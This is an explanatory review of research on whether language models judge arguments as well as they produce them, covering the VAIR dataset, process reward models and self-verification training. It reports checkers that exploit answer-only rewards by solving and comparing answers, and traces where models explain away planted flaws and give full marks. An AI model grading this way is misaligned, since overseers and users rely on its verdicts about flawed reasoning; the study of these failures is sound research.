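# Can training language models to critique and check each other's reasoning narrow the gap between producing and evaluating arguments?

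## What it means to produce, check and critique an argument

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Since 2024 developers have trained many of these models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. These "reasoning models" solve school mathematics almost without error, and Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) note in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* that the best of them now solve open problems in research mathematics on their own. The same models also filter candidate solutions, grade proofs, review papers and supply the rewards that train other models. Judging a solution is a different task from writing one, though, and a model that is very good at writing solutions can still accept bad arguments. Researchers have tried several kinds of training to improve models' judging, most of which have models criticise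 their own reasoning or each other's.

### Three tasks on one problem

Psychologists who study reasoning often use this puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Production means writing a solution from scratch. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs x dollars, then 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, so the ball costs five cents. Researchers usually score production by the final answer alone.

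Evaluation, or verification, means deciding whether someone else's solution is sound. Suppose the solution reads: "The bat costs $1.00. That leaves $0.10. The ball costs 10 cents." A checker can put the answer back into the problem. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, so the solution is wrong.

A critic is a person or model that writes a critique, a text that identifies flaws in a solution or confirms that it has none. Here, the critic might write that the first line wrongly sets the price of the bat at a dollar, when the bat should cost a dollar more than the ball. The judge, also a person or model, gives the final verdict, with or without a critique. A correct verdict can be based on a bad critique, such as one that rejects a wrong solution for a flaw that the solution does not have.

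Another solution might read: "The bat costs $1.00. That leaves $0.10. Half of that is $0.05. The ball costs 5 cents." The answer is right, but the argument doesn't support it. The first line is false, nothing justifies the halving, and a one-dollar bat with a five-cent ball would cost $1.05, not $1.10. A checker who solves the puzzle and only compares answers will pass this solution, while one who checks the first line against the problem will reject it. Sun and colleagues call the tendency to accept flawed reasoning because its conclusion is right "answer confirmation bias", and they found that frontier models were far worse at marking solutions of this sort than at solving the same problems.

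### Why checking ought to be easier

The usual expectation that checking an answer is easier than producing one comes from computer science. Solving a large sudoku requires searching through many possible grids, while checking a finished grid only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes. Formally, solving generalised sudoku is NP-hard, and checking a solution takes polynomial time. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) started from this intuition to study models that improve by checking their own answers, and found that it holds only in some cases. On 288 small sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved about 9% unaided, and discarding the attempts it judged wrong raised that by 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one percentage point. This makes sense, since a model that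 hasn't learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

An argument in ordinary language leaves steps out, so the reader has to decide whether each omission is harmless, and complexity theory does not guarantee that this is easy. The sudoku comparison hides this difficulty because a finished grid can be checked without knowing how anyone solved it.

Evidence from human reasoning supports the intuition, but only under some conditions. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), proposed that reasoning exists mainly for exchanging arguments with other people. On this theory, speakers have little reason to look for flaws in their arguments in advance, because they can answer objections as listeners raise them. Listeners have to be more careful, because they could be misled by accepting a bad argument or miss something useful by rejecting a good one. Mercier reviewed the experiments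 in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016) and concluded that people are "biased and lazy" when they produce arguments but demanding and fairly objective when they assess other people's. For example, most people who try the bat-and-ball problem alone get it wrong, but in a group, one member with the right solution nearly always convinces the rest.

Dual-process theorists offer a rival to this theory. They hold that slow, deliberate reasoning serves to correct a person's own fast intuitions, and they say little about argument between people (Mercier, 2025, *Reasoning and Argumentation*).

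*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) reports the most direct test. In the study, 237 people answered five short logic problems and justified each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. For one problem, the argument was actually their own, and the screen attributed a different answer to them. Among those who did not notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it defended an invalid answer (66%) than when it defended the valid one (41%), so they could to some extent tell bad arguments from good ones. The share of valid answers in this group rose from 41% to 62%.

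A second experiment, with 174 people, added a round in which participants first answered by intuition and then had to justify their answer. Few changed their answer when they wrote the justification, and they abandoned valid and invalid answers at about the same rate. When they later saw their own arguments presented as someone else's, they rejected 58% of them.

Trouche and colleagues left about half the participants in each experiment out of the main analysis because those participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice, so those who remained were weaker reasoners than the original sample. They also believed the answer they were defending was their own, so some of the rejections may reflect reluctance to change it.

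Trouche and colleagues draw on older work showing that people who already agree with a conclusion check the argument for it more superficially, and are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, than people who disagree. A model that reads a flawed solution whose answer matches its own is in the situation where people check least carefully. In that situation, Sun and colleagues' human volunteers scored about six points lower than they did when solving problems themselves. The same reasoning suggests why one might want an opponent, as in debate, where models argue before a judge.

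### Early signs that models are the other way round

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks. In one version of each task, they wrote a response; in the other, they chose the right one from a list. On 10 of the 13 tasks, at least one of the models beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a document every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. Because the study compares models with people, it shows that models choose worse than people who write equally well would, but leaves open whether a model chooses worse than it writes.

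*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) compared how well models answered 905 trivia questions with how well they judged other models' answers. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly and judged 80% correctly. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 79% and 62%. Google's PaLM-2 was better at judging than answering, with 66% and 70%. Even on questions a model had answered correctly, its verdicts were right only 80 to 90% of the time, so it did not reliably apply knowledge it had. Much of the shortfall in judging came from one weak model whose answers were often wrong or rambling. GPT-4 judged that model's answers with 64% accuracy, and those of GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 with 88% and 87%.

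Both papers show that the lag can exist, but they don't show how large it is today, because the models they study are now old and trivia answers contain little reasoning to evaluate.

### What the training rewards

Sun and colleagues suspect that the lag comes from the way developers train reasoning models, though they did not vary the training to find out. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes many solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with a reference, and training makes the solutions that passed more likely. The algebra above and the bogus halving argument both end at five cents, so they receive the same reward. Over many problems the reward does favour good reasoning, because a bogus method that works on one problem will usually fail on the next. But the model gets no reward for spotting a bad step in someone else's work.

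An answer label, as used here, records only whether the final answer matches the reference answer. A reasoning label records whether the steps are valid, whatever the answer. The halving argument gets the answer label "correct" and the reasoning label "flawed". Answer labels take almost no work to produce once a reference answer exists, while reasoning labels traditionally need a competent person to read every line. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared training on the two. Feedback on outcomes was enough to achieve a low rate of wrong final answers, and it needed fewer labels. Achieving a low rate of errors in the steps required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it.

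A process reward model is meant to supply that feedback automatically by scoring the validity of each step in a solution. Training one requires a label for every step, and developers often estimate these labels with a Monte Carlo method to save human labour. They cut the solution off after a given step, have a language model finish it several times, and score the step by the share of finishes that reach the correct final answer.

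If the bogus solution to the puzzle is cut off after "The bat costs $1.00," a strong model asked to finish it may well notice the mistake, start again and reach five cents in seven tries out of eight. The false step then scores 0.875. Sun and colleagues conjecture that process reward models inherit answer confirmation bias in this way. The label is meant to assess the reasoning step but measures how often the model reaches the right answer from it, so it becomes less reliable as the model gets better at producing solutions.

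The same question arises for any checker trained by reinforcement learning. If training rewards a verdict for matching an answer label, the checker can earn full reward by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without reading the argument.

### Scoring a checker

Suppose a checker sees 100 solutions, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct. A checker that accepts everything scores 80% but catches none of the wrong solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats accuracy as an incomplete guide to a checker's usefulness. The table compares that checker with two that do some checking.

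| Verdicts on 80 right and 20 wrong solutions | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | Macro-F1 | MCC | Accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 80% |
| Accepts 70 of the right, rejects 15 of the wrong | 85% | 25% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 93.3% |
| Accepts 56 of the right, rejects 16 of the wrong | 72% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 93.3% |

A checker makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong or flawed solution, and its false acceptance rate is the share of such solutions it accepts. A checker that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, so the rate should be reported alongside the share of sound solutions that the checker rejects.

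Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the two verdicts, accept and reject. For the middle checker, 15 of its 25 rejections are correct (60%), and it rejects 15 of the 20 wrong solutions (75%). The harmonic mean of those two shares, called F1, is 0.67. The same calculation for its acceptances gives 0.90, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures how closely verdicts follow the truth. It runs from −1 through 0, for verdicts unrelated to the truth, to 1 for perfect ones. Write TP for right solutions accepted, TN for wrong ones rejected, FP for wrong ones accepted and FN for right ones rejected. Then

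MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The middle checker's MCC is (70 × 15 − 5 × 10) / √(75 × 80 × 20 × 25) = 1000 / 1732, or about 0.58. For the checker that accepts everything, the formula gives 0 / 0, which is set to 0 by convention. The five-point difference in accuracy badly understates how much better the middle checker is.

All of these numbers depend on how "right" is defined. If solutions are labelled by their final answers, the halving argument counts as right, and a checker that rejects it is scored as wrong.

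### Two meanings of "gap"

The research literature uses nearly the same phrase for two quantities, and a method can improve one and leave the other alone.

Song and colleagues have a model write many solutions to each problem (128 in their experiments) and score each one, then filter out those with poor scores. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the remaining solutions minus the accuracy of the original batch. A large gap is desirable because it means the model's own checks contain information that further training can use. When they repeated the cycle of filtering and retraining, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Lu and colleagues use a similar measure called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right.

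The production-evaluation gap of Sun and colleagues is the amount by which a model's accuracy at evaluating reasoning falls below its accuracy at producing solutions to the same problems, and a large gap is undesirable.

The table shows how much the two gaps can differ. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems and then marks its own solutions. If it marks like the middle checker, filtering gains 13.3 points and evaluation is five points ahead of production. If it marks like the bottom checker, filtering gains the same 13.3 points, but evaluation is eight points behind production. So a model can be worse at evaluating than at producing and still gain from checking its own work. If it accepts everything, both gaps are zero, which is a reason to always report a false acceptance rate or an MCC with either gap.

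Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained three small models together. The models answered each question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and each then trained on its own response. The less an earlier response helped to predict the last one, the larger the update. Feng and colleagues report that the generation-verification gap shrank by 26–40% and that answer accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics benchmarks. The accuracy gains show that the models got better at producing answers. The smaller gap means that filtering those answers now adds less. This would happen if production had caught up with checking, but also if checking had got worse, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the models judge arguments better.

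### Three tests for a training method

A checker's score on its own output, or on output from the model it trained with, may carry over poorly to solutions from other models. A checker that trains against one model can learn little beyond that model's habits. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. They found that models that solved more problems also accepted more of the wrong solutions written by themselves or by models in the same family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Using checkers to filter solutions helped least when models checked their own.

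A test of whether models have become better at evaluating arguments needs solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. On all other solutions, a checker can do nearly as well by solving the problem and comparing answers as by reading the argument, so a stronger solver will look like a better judge. Lu and colleagues scored their checkers against final answers, so their results cannot show whether the checkers got better at detecting flawed reasoning behind right answers. The test also needs labels for whether the reasoning is sound, and some solutions with sound reasoning so that a checker can't pass by rejecting everything.

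The gap between production and evaluation can widen even when evaluation improves. If training raises a model's production accuracy from 80% to 90% and its evaluation accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gap grows from ten points to twelve. The gap can also shrink because production got worse, so researchers need to measure both before and after training, on the same problems. The two scales are also not quite comparable. Random guessing gets half of all sound-or-unsound verdicts right but solves almost no open-ended mathematics problems, so a model at 90% on production and 60% on evaluation is further behind on evaluation than the thirty-point gap suggests.

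## The VAIR study: right answers that hide flawed reasoning

Sun and colleagues built VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), a dataset of solutions like the bogus halving argument. They posted the study in June 2026 and revised it in November, replacing some of the earlier figures.

### How the dataset works

VAIR has 1,001 items, each a mathematics problem with a flawed solution. The problems come from two collections, GSM8K, which has school word problems, and MATH, which has harder competition problems. About half the items use the versions of these collections in ProcessBench, a benchmark from December 2024, because models are less likely to have seen its solutions in training.

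The items contain four kinds of flaw. In 256, the reasoning is circular, and the solution asserts the answer in confident academic language without deriving anything. In 258, the problem lacks a fact that the solution uses anyway. In 228, the solution skips a necessary step, and in 259 it contains all the steps in scrambled order.

One of the skipped-step items concerns a 60-mile bike trip. Henry first stopped after 20 miles, and his second stop was 15 miles before the end. The task is to find how far he rode between the stops. A full solution shows that 60 − 20 = 40 miles remained after the first stop, and that 40 − 15 = 25 miles lay between the two. The VAIR solution includes the first subtraction but skips the second. It goes straight from 40 miles remaining to the correct answer of 25, and the 15 miles don't appear anywhere in it.

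The items are based on 861 problems, which Sun and colleagues also used for three comparisons. Models solved each problem from scratch, graded a sound solution to it, and graded a solution by Google's Gemini 3 Flash that had flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. Grading the sound solutions exposes any checker that rejects everything.

The models graded each solution from 0 to 3 and were told to judge only the validity of the reasoning. A 3 means complete and accurate, and any lower grade counts as catching the flaw. This scoring is generous, because a model gets credit even if it objects to something other than the planted flaw. One of the six graded examples in the prompt scrambles the steps of a correct solution and gets a 1. None of the examples skips a step, though the rubric lists "logical leaps" among the errors that earn a 1.

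### Models compared with people

All nine reasoning models in the study solved at least 94.7% of the problems and gave full marks to nearly all the sound solutions. On the VAIR solutions, all of which are flawed, OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2%, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught 83.4%. The gap between producing and evaluating solutions is therefore at least 69 percentage points for o1, 43 for GPT-5 and 11 for Claude Fable 5.

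The models did far better when the answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues worried that Gemini's writing style might make those solutions easy to spot, so they had Gemini write 240 new ones in the style of the original sound solutions. Five frontier models still caught between 88.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 99.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of them. But the errors in these solutions include arithmetic slips and wrong formulas, not the four VAIR flaws, so the kind of flaw may explain some of the difference between the two sets.

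For the human comparison, 195 people recruited online either solved problems or graded solutions. The solvers got 80.8% of the problems right, and the graders caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, a gap of about six points. Their problems came from GSM8K and were easier than the models', because about half of VAIR comes from MATH. Participants had at least a secondary education and earned ten cents for each correct answer or grade. They could use a calculator but not AI.

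Claude Fable 5 caught a larger share of the flaws than people did, on a harder mix of problems. Its gap is wider because it solves almost everything, so people's smaller gap does not make them better checkers. Weak solvers can also score points on VAIR without finding the flaw, if they work out a wrong answer and reject the solution because its answer is different. About a fifth of people's own answers were wrong, so this could explain part of the 74.5% of flaws that people caught. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because people accepted sound solutions significantly more often than they caught flawed ones, so they rejected at most about a quarter of the sound ones.

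### Does the right answer cause the mistake?

Sun and colleagues attribute the models' failures to answer confirmation bias, and they first looked for it in the reasoning traces that models write before grading. In its trace on the bike trip, DeepSeek-R1 writes that the student never refers to the 15 miles. It then assumes that the student "internally used the 15-mile information", calls the omission minor and gives full marks.

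In another item, a man watches a 52-hour show over five days. The solution starts by adding 22 hours to 11, before working out either number. In its trace, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first confirms that the final answer is correct, then recalculates each day's viewing, calls the order of the steps "not ideal" and gives full marks.

To count such cases, the researchers had a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, label each trace. In a substantial share of traces, the checker solved the problem itself and compared answers. Checkers missed flaws or explained them away when the answer was right, but not when it was wrong.

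The labels are rough, though. The researchers also labelled 100 traces by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed 73% of the time on whether the checker had solved the problem first. Random labelling in the same proportions would agree about 51% of the time. A trace is also labelled as solving first only if the checker glosses over the student's steps, so a checker that solved the problem and then read the solution carefully fits neither category. The labels therefore can't show that solving first leads to missed flaws.

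A trace also may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30 to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answer. Sun and colleagues raise the same caveat, and they then examined the internal workings of four models with public weights.

Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a solution's reasoning was sound, using the activations at the end of the solution, just before the model began evaluating it. The training examples were sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. For OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89%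 accurate on new examples of these two types. Its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model accepted. They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of flawed reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict, because the sound solutions in the training examples were exactly the ones the model accepted. Such a probe would be wrong about every flawed solution that the model accepted. The same objection applies to probes that the researchers ran at ten points during the evaluation. For wrongly accepted solutions, the estimated probability that the reasoning was sound climbed from about 0.5 to above 0.8 just before the verdict, but a probe that predicted the verdict would show the same rise.

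A probe trained on all three groups avoids this problem. On GPT-oss-20B, its accuracy on the wrongly accepted solutions was still near chance, but results vary widely by type of flaw. Each cell in the table gives the share of flawed solutions that the model rejected, followed by the probe's accuracy.

| Kind of flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% / 97.3% | 88.3% / 95.8% | 100% / 98.1% |
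| Missing premise | 68.2% / 66.4% | 63.0% / 68.0% | 73.2% / 78.0% |
| Skipped step | 41.1% / 56.9% | 13.7% / 65.5% | 37.5% / 70.0% |
| Scrambled steps | 22.8% / 84.0% | 17.2% / 84.1% | 50.0% / 92.5% |

GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of the scrambled solutions, while the probe identified 84.0% as flawed. If both figures cover the same solutions, the probe caught at least 79% of the scrambled solutions that the model accepted. The model's activations contained information about the misordered steps that its verdicts did not reflect. This fits the trace in which the model called the order "not ideal" but gave full marks. For missing premises, the probes did little or no better than the verdicts, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a failure to detect the flaw.

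To test whether the answer affects the verdict, the researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted, added one to the final answer, and recorded the activations at the answer's position. They then copied those activations into a run on the original solution. The text stayed the same, but the model processed the answer as though it were the wrong number. The table gives the flip rate, the share of these solutions that the model then rejected. The last column shows the rate when activations were swapped only in the layer where the probe was most accurate.

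| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations swapped in all layers | Activations swapped in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

These rates show that the verdict depends heavily on the answer, but not that the right answer had kept the model from finding the flaw, because a model should reject a wrong answer whatever the reasoning. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B changed its verdict on a vacuous solution to an algebra problem because a coefficient was 22 where it had calculated 21. In another, it accepted an equally vacuous solution even after the swap, and still called the answer correct. Flip rates also did not differ significantly between the four kinds of flaw, which is what one would expect if the models were simply rejecting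 wrong answers.

It would be more telling to measure how often the new rejections name the planted flaw. Without that measure, there is good evidence that checkers rely on the answer and give the steps too little weight, but weaker evidence that a right answer makes them overlook flaws they would otherwise catch.

### Why process reward models fail too

Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models, which should do better because they are designed to score steps, along with Jev, a recent model that grades whole solutions. The four caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the VAIR flaws, compared with 69.5% to 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers.

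The 67.8% is the result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the 72-billion-parameter version did no better. The smaller model rejected 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a skipped step. It rejected only about 21% of sound solutions, so it could partly distinguish them from solutions with a skipped step. Sun and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing the 49% as chance level.

One possible cause is that these models give too little weight to what came before a step. Each line of a scrambled solution is fine by itself, and only its position is wrong. The other possible cause is the Monte Carlo method of labelling steps by repeated completion, which has two common versions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines the soft label as the share of K completions that reach the right answer, and the hard label as 1 if at least one does and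 0 otherwise.

The hard label can easily pass a false step. If each of K completions independently recovers from the step with probability p, the step passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With eight completions and a one-in-five chance of recovery, a false step passes 83% of the time.

Skipped steps are an even worse problem. In the bike-trip solution, the line that gives 40 miles remaining rightly gets a label of 1, because a competent model continuing from there will subtract 15 and reach 25. But the unsupported claim that Henry rode 25 miles between the stops also gets a 1, because completions that start after it only have to repeat the number. More completions would not help, because the flaw is in how the solution reached 25 and the label depends only on whether the completions end there.

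*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared process reward models trained on labels from different sources. On ProcessBench, each model had to find the first error in a solution or report that there was none. Its score was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. Each model also picked the best of eight solutions, and its choice was judged by the final answer.

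| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first error | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completion | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on labels from repeated completion led to slightly more right answers than the model trained on human labels, but it was much worse at finding errors, even though it had three times as many training examples. On the hardest problems, from the Omni-MATH benchmark, it located 12.1% of errors, while the model trained on human labels located 29.8%.

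*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from repeated completion with human labels on ProcessBench. When the method put an error in the wrong place, it usually put it too late, because the completing model had repaired the real error and failed only after later ones accumulated. For a strong Qwen model, these late labels were concentrated on problems it could usually solve, which supports Sun and colleagues' explanation. But labels on such problems were also more accurate overall, since weak models often fail to finish a solution that is correct so far. A better solver therefore marks fewer correct steps as wrong but places more errors too late.

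Ding and colleagues' remedy would not help with VAIR. They weight the labels to account for how well the completing model solves each problem, which improved error-finding considerably. But to save computation, when the model usually solves a problem, they assume that every step is correct in any solution with the right answer. A solution like the bike trip could therefore enter the training data as an example of sound reasoning.

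But repeated completion may not be the main cause of the VAIR failures. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the two Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested, kept only the training solutions for which a language model judge and the completions agreed on where the error was. In their trial, this filter retained about 40% of the data. It removes many bad labels, but not those where the judge and the completions miss the same flaw. Using VAIR to test a process reward model trained only on human labels would help show whether repeated completion is the main cause.

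### Are skipped and scrambled steps real flaws?

A sympathetic reader can easily fill in the subtraction missing from the bike-trip solution, and a teacher might reasonably give it full marks. If full marks are right, part of the gap comes from a disagreement about how strictly to grade.

The instructions partly count against this reading. The 0-to-3 rubric includes a scrambled solution with a grade of 1, yet GPT-5.4 gave full marks to a scrambled solution. The open models also received a shorter prompt that required them to mark a solution "incorrect" for any logical gap or leap, even if the answer was right. That prompt has no rule about the order of steps, so accepting scrambled solutions under it is more defensible. But it clearly covers skipped steps, and all four open models still showed a gap between production and evaluation.

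The results look much better when both disputed kinds of flaw are left out. When the rejection rates above are weighted by the number of items, GPT-oss-20B caught about 57% of all the flaws, but about 81% of the circular arguments and missing premises. For Qwen3-235B the figures are 66% and 87%. Even so, these models accepted between a quarter and a third of the solutions that relied on a fact the problem never gave, a weakness that is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

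Other judges have shown the same tolerance for omissions. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted steps from the middle of 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. With 70% of the middle steps gone, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini still rated the solutions' completeness at about 3 out of 4. When Mittal and Arike instead replaced one step with a false one and left the ending unchanged, the three models reported an error in 88 to 94% of the solutions. But when asked to locate an error, the models also reported one in 40 to 55% of the unaltered solutions. A judge's strictness depends a good deal on what the prompt asks for, so a low score on VAIR partly reflects the prompt.

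Models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning when nobody has planted the flaws. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check DeepSeek-R1's and QwQ-32B's solutions to 146 competition problems. Both models were trained on outcomes. They got 117 answers right, but the reasoning was sound in only 58 of those. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they got 13 answers right, none with sound reasoning. The flaws included guessing from a few examples and assuming the conclusion.

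*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes "miracle steps", where a model writes several confused lines and then the correct value with no derivation. The jump to 25 miles also skips the derivation, but a reader can fill that gap with one subtraction. After a miracle step, there may be no valid route from the earlier lines to the answer. VAIR's skipped steps are therefore a mild version of a common problem, and a checker that accepts them might still catch the serious cases.

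### Incentives to check carefully

Sun and colleagues did not test any training method. They note in a footnote that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better than the other models, especially on missing premises and scrambled steps, and that some developers may already have found ways to improve evaluation. These developers might have trained for this directly, or their models might have improved as a side effect of other changes, such as following grading instructions more closely.

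They suggest penalizing models for accepting bad arguments, which would give them the incentive that human listeners have. One way to do this is to train a critic against a model that plants errors. For flaws like those in VAIR, the penalty would have to be based on labels for the reasoning, because every solution in the dataset reaches the correct answer.

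## Training a model to judge its own solutions

A model can be trained to judge solutions whose final answers a program has already checked, with a reward for each correct verdict. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small models this way on the models' own solutions, with no reward for solving problems. The models became better at judging solutions, and about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them.

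### How the training works

Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on a widely used collection of mathematics problems. In each training step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and a program labeled each solution's answer.

Only 128 of these 1,024 solutions go on to the judging stage. Chen and colleagues discard solutions that are malformed, too long or without a single final answer. They also discard problems where all eight solutions are wrong, since these are probably too hard for the model to learn from. They then take equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the rest, spread over many problems. The model judges each one eight times, and a verdict earns a reward if it matches the label.

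Most solutions are wrong early in training and right later on, so without the balance, the model could get most of the reward by always giving the more common verdict.

Another shortcut is to judge the problem instead of the solution. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) trained a separate checker on answer labels and got better results after leaving out problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. Shi and Jin argue that such problems teach a checker to accept solutions to easy problems and reject solutions to hard ones. Chen and colleagues don't describe filtering out problems with only right solutions, so their models may have learned this shortcut to some extent.

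It is also unclear how much of a solution their judging prompt includes. In their notation, which separates the reasoning from the final prediction, the prompt contains only the problem and the prediction. Taken literally, this means the model judges an answer without the steps that led to it. But they also call the prediction a "solution", so the prompt may include some of the working.

### How a verdict changes the model

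The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the eight verdicts on the same solution with one another. If verdict j earns the reward r_j, its advantage is

A_j = (r_j − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes verdicts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how far one update can move the model.

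Suppose six of the eight verdicts are right, and a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each right verdict gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433, or about +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433, or about −1.73. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger absolute value. If only one verdict is right, it gets about +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get about −0.38 each.

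If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that solution. A model that accepts everything therefore can't improve until it rejects some solutions by chance.

The advantage applies to the verdict and everything the model wrote before it. A correct verdict with a bad critique therefore gets the same reward as one whose critique finds the real error.

### Judging another model's solutions

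Chen and colleagues tested the trained models as judges of solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on judging improved evaluation at every size, but its advantage over training on solving fell from 16.4 points in the smallest model to 10.5 in the next and 0.7 in the largest. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not bring a corresponding improvement in judging. That holds for the two smaller models, but in the largest, learning to solve improved judging almost as much as learning to judge did. The advantage might return in bigger models, which they did not test, but the trend gives no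 reason to expect it.

The accuracies are also hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the test solutions were right. If 70% were, a checker that accepted every solution would have beaten all nine scores. The smallest model started below the 50% expected from random guessing, so part of its large gain may have come from correcting a simple bias, such as nearly always giving the same verdict.

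Some evidence suggests that the new verdicts were useful. Chen and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter models solve each problem 32 times and choose an answer by majority vote, with and without using the model's own verdicts. For the model trained to judge, using the verdicts raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench. For the model trained to solve, using the verdicts lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 54.2% to 53.0%.

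### Why solving improved too

Chen and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training in two ways. In the first, the model spends 400 steps learning to judge and then 600 learning to solve. In the second, it alternates between judging and solving, and each judging phase uses solutions the model has just written. The researchers compared both with an older method that mixes the two tasks in every step. The table shows average solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

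| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating did best in the smallest and largest models, though in the largest it beat solving-only training by only 1.4 points. In the 3-billion-parameter model, adding solving practice to judging practice did not improve the score. These scores measure only how well the models solve problems, so they don't show whether a model keeps its skill at judging after it returns to training on solving.

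The models trained only to judge also wrote shorter solutions than those trained to solve. The average length was 1,227 tokens (words or word fragments) instead of 1,604 for the smallest model, and 1,152 instead of 4,458 for the largest. Compared with training on solving, training the largest model to judge made its accuracy 3.8 points higher on MATH500 but 6.4 points lower on the 2025 AIME, a hard American math competition with 30 problems.

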